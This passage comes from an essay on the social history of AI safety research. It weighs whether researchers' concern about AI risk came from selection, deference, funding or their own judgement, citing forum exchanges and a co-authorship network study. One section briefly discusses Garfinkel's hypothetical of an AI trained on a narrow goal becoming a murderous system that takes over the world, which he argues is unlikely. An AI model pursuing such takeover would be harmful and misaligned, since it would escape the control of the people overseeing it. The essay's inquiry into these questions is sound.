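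Alignment's poor reputation among academics probably strengthened selection. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra of Harvard compared their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Academics who wanted their colleagues' respect therefore had a reason to avoid the subject, and those who worked on it anyway were more likely to care about it already.

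Inside the network, the desire for status could encourage agreement. LessWrong's moderators review every newcomer's first contributions, and votes from users with more karma count for more, according to *From paperclips to bombs*. Newcomers who want to be heard therefore have some incentive to write what established users like. However, some of LessWrong's most popular posts attacked its founder's institute or arguments, so users evidently rewarded some kinds of disagreement.

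Researchers can also narrow their choice of colleagues by favoring people they know, without testing anyone's beliefs. Alex Altair, an independent researcher choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. In a small community, the people he knows are likely to have read the same essays.

Selection also affects what studies of the field can find. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with people who worked on AI safety about what they expected to happen and what the field had done wrong. Their criticisms included insularity, a lack of independent thought and too much reliance on theoretical arguments, but everyone in the sample was at least partly convinced of the risk. To separate selection from persuasion, researchers would need to ask newcomers about the danger before they joined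 a forum or workshop and again afterwards, and include those who left.

### Did people judge the argument for themselves?

Max Daniel, another effective altruist who knew FHI well, replied to Garfinkel that he mostly remembered things differently. He recalled that when he began talking to researchers in mid-2016, the main positions already existed, including MIRI's and Christiano's prosaic alignment, and no view seemed especially dominant. By the summer of 2017, staff at important organisations were saying that something else had replaced Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's picture of AI risk. Daniel also cited Dewey's criticism of MIRI, published that summer, as evidence of much older disagreements.

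Daniel agreed there had been some unhealthy deference, especially in 2016. People around him had analysed brief, cryptic remarks at length after hearing them third-hand. At one point they worried because "people at OpenAI" expected powerful AI soon, without knowing who these people were or how soon they meant. He thought he and the others would have learned more from an online course in machine learning.

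He did not think many people had changed their minds since 2017. He thought average opinion had shifted mainly because younger people had arrived who tended to know machine learning and agree with Christiano. On this account, the disagreement over methods comes from selection, because people choose the school that suits their training.

Rohin Shah disputed this, pointing out that none of the people Daniel had in mind came from machine learning. Shah had been studying programming languages before he joined CHAI, Adam Gleave had worked on systems that run across many computers, and Christiano's doctorate was in theoretical computer science. Shah suspected that they had all chosen machine learning "because we disagreed with MIRI's approach". Daniel accepted the correction and said he was something of a counterexample himself, having trained in pure mathematics but long doubted the value of MIRI's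 mathematical research.

Shah's reply is good evidence that some prominent researchers chose their methods by judging the arguments. His account of the other two was secondhand, but Christiano's published criticisms of MIRI support it. The three men disagreed with MIRI about how to make AI safe, but not about whether it was dangerous.

Shah also said that his experience of the community matched Garfinkel's account better than Daniel's. Unlike Daniel, he had heard people seriously suggest that a doctorate might take too long, and he wondered whether opinion differed between the San Francisco Bay Area and Europe. All three men were relying on memory, and each knew only part of a scattered community. Deference may have been much more common in some places than in others.

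### Did belief come before the money?

Most founders held their beliefs before they received funding. Christiano wrote about containing a dangerous AI five years before his FLI grant, and Russell dated his conviction to three years before Open Philanthropy paid for CHAI. Open Philanthropy can't have caused beliefs that its grantees already held, and some of those grantees had helped to persuade Karnofsky.

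The timing is weaker evidence of independence from the network's ideas than from its money, because Christiano, Musk and Altman all encountered its arguments before its grants reached them or their organisations. This early exposure matters more for Musk than for Christiano, who clearly checked what he read.

Funding also didn't always come before research, even later. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that interpretability received about 37 times as much scientific attention as one would expect from its roughly $1 million in recorded grants. That figure overstates how far research got ahead of funding, because companies paid for much of the work and their spending does not appear in lists of grants. In AI governance, funding grew before publications did, which is at least consistent with funders drawing people into the subject.

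### Did funded groups dissent?

Garfinkel is a useful case because he worked at FHI, which Bostrom directed and which received money from Open Philanthropy. Yet he told forum readers that he no longer found the central argument of Bostrom's book very compelling. One of his reasons was that engineers develop an AI system's goals and abilities together. He argued that a house-cleaning robot trained only to minimise dust would do something obviously stupid long before it learned to take over the world, and engineers would then correct its goal. Because hand-written goals fail so quickly, he also expected developers to replace them with methods for learning what people want.

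A catastrophe of this kind would therefore happen only if apparently promising training methods still produced murderous systems and nobody noticed until it was too late. Garfinkel doubted both conditions, though he continued to regard AI safety as a high priority. He had evidently thought about the argument for himself, and his position at FHI did not stop him from publicly rejecting a large part of it.

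A reader objected that LessWrong users had noticed many of the same problems years earlier. Garfinkel agreed, and named Robin Hanson and Katja Grace (the lead researcher of AI Impacts), who had written good criticisms more than a decade before. So the network had critics, but their criticism took a long time to change average opinion, which is a sign of deference, or at least of too little attention to objections.

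Daniel wrote that opinions on AI risk varied enormously even within FHI, and that he had shared an office for months with people whose views he thought were badly wrong without ever discussing those views with them. His experience suggests that people can work side by side and still hold independent opinions. But if they never argue, their agreement about the basic danger doesn't show that the belief has survived criticism.

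None of the four lineages concluded that catastrophic risk from AI was negligible. Even if each had investigated the question with an open mind, their agreement would be only limited evidence that the danger is real, because a researcher who decided the risk was negligible would have little reason to stay in the field, and funders concerned about AI risk would have little reason to keep paying her. Dissent about methods, timing or the size of the risk is common in the record, but people who dismissed the risk entirely would mostly be missing from it.

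### How much contact did the field have with its critics?

Researchers are less likely to hear a good objection if they work mainly with people who agree with them. The most detailed measurements come from a study of AI safety and AI ethics. Ethics researchers tend to concentrate on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, and some argue that talk of extinction takes money and attention away from those harms.

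Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 terms associated with safety and 102 associated with ethics, then had a language model discard irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. About 45 per cent of the papers used only safety terms, 46 per cent only ethics terms, and the rest both. They then mapped who had written with whom among the 4,564 authors with more than one paper.

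They built two kinds of artificial network to test whether chance could explain the gaps. In one, they kept all the collaborations but assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. In the other, they kept each author's number of collaborators but changed who the collaborators were.

| Measure | Real network | Random labels | Random collaborators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborations within the same category | 83.1% | significantly lower | significantly lower |
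| Shortest chains of co-authors between the fields that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Pairs of safety and ethics authors linked within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% | — |

The first and last rows are good evidence that the fields were more separate than chance would explain. The middle row is weaker evidence. Roytburg and Miller call the connection between the fields fragile because it relies on a few people, and removing the 100 best-connected authors eliminates every chain that ran through the top 1 per cent. But the same thing happens when the labels are random. A network with a few very prolific authors will depend on them however we divide it, so this fragility is weak evidence about the division between safety and ethics. Also, 51 per cent of the authors in the network had used terms from both fields, so many researchers did not belong clearly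 to either.

The study can't show how isolated the four lineages were from their critics. Its data start in 2020, when most of the lineages were already well established, and it doesn't identify which authors belonged to which lineage. It leaves out forum posts and papers that never reached a conference, which include much of MIRI's and Christiano's work. Many of its "safety" authors may have no opinion about existential catastrophe. Roytburg and Miller also didn't measure arguments between people who never wrote a paper together, such as Russell's exchange with LeCun.

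Even a perfect measurement of this gap would not show which of three explanations is right. Safety researchers might have little contact with ethicists because their community discourages it, because the two groups attracted different people from the start, or because each group has considered the other's arguments and found them unconvincing. Many ethicists also object to how much priority safety researchers give to extinction, which is a different question from how likely extinction is.

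### Did the argument persuade people with nothing to gain?

Hinton and Bengio, the best-known examples, didn't need grants or jobs from the lineages, so money and status within the network can hardly explain their conversions. Progress in AI changed their minds, so judgement of new evidence fits their cases better than deference or selection.

Other capable outsiders examined the case and remained unconvinced. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, for example, read the specialists' reasons and still gave AI a very low chance of causing extinction. If the argument were strong enough to persuade any careful reader, more of them should have changed their minds.

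But outsiders are not always neutral. Before 2015, dismissing the danger protected a machine-learning researcher's reputation among colleagues who thought the subject was fringe, and people who build AI for a living have a reason to think it is safe. So concern for status and money could have produced some of the disbelief outside the network, as well as some of the belief within it.
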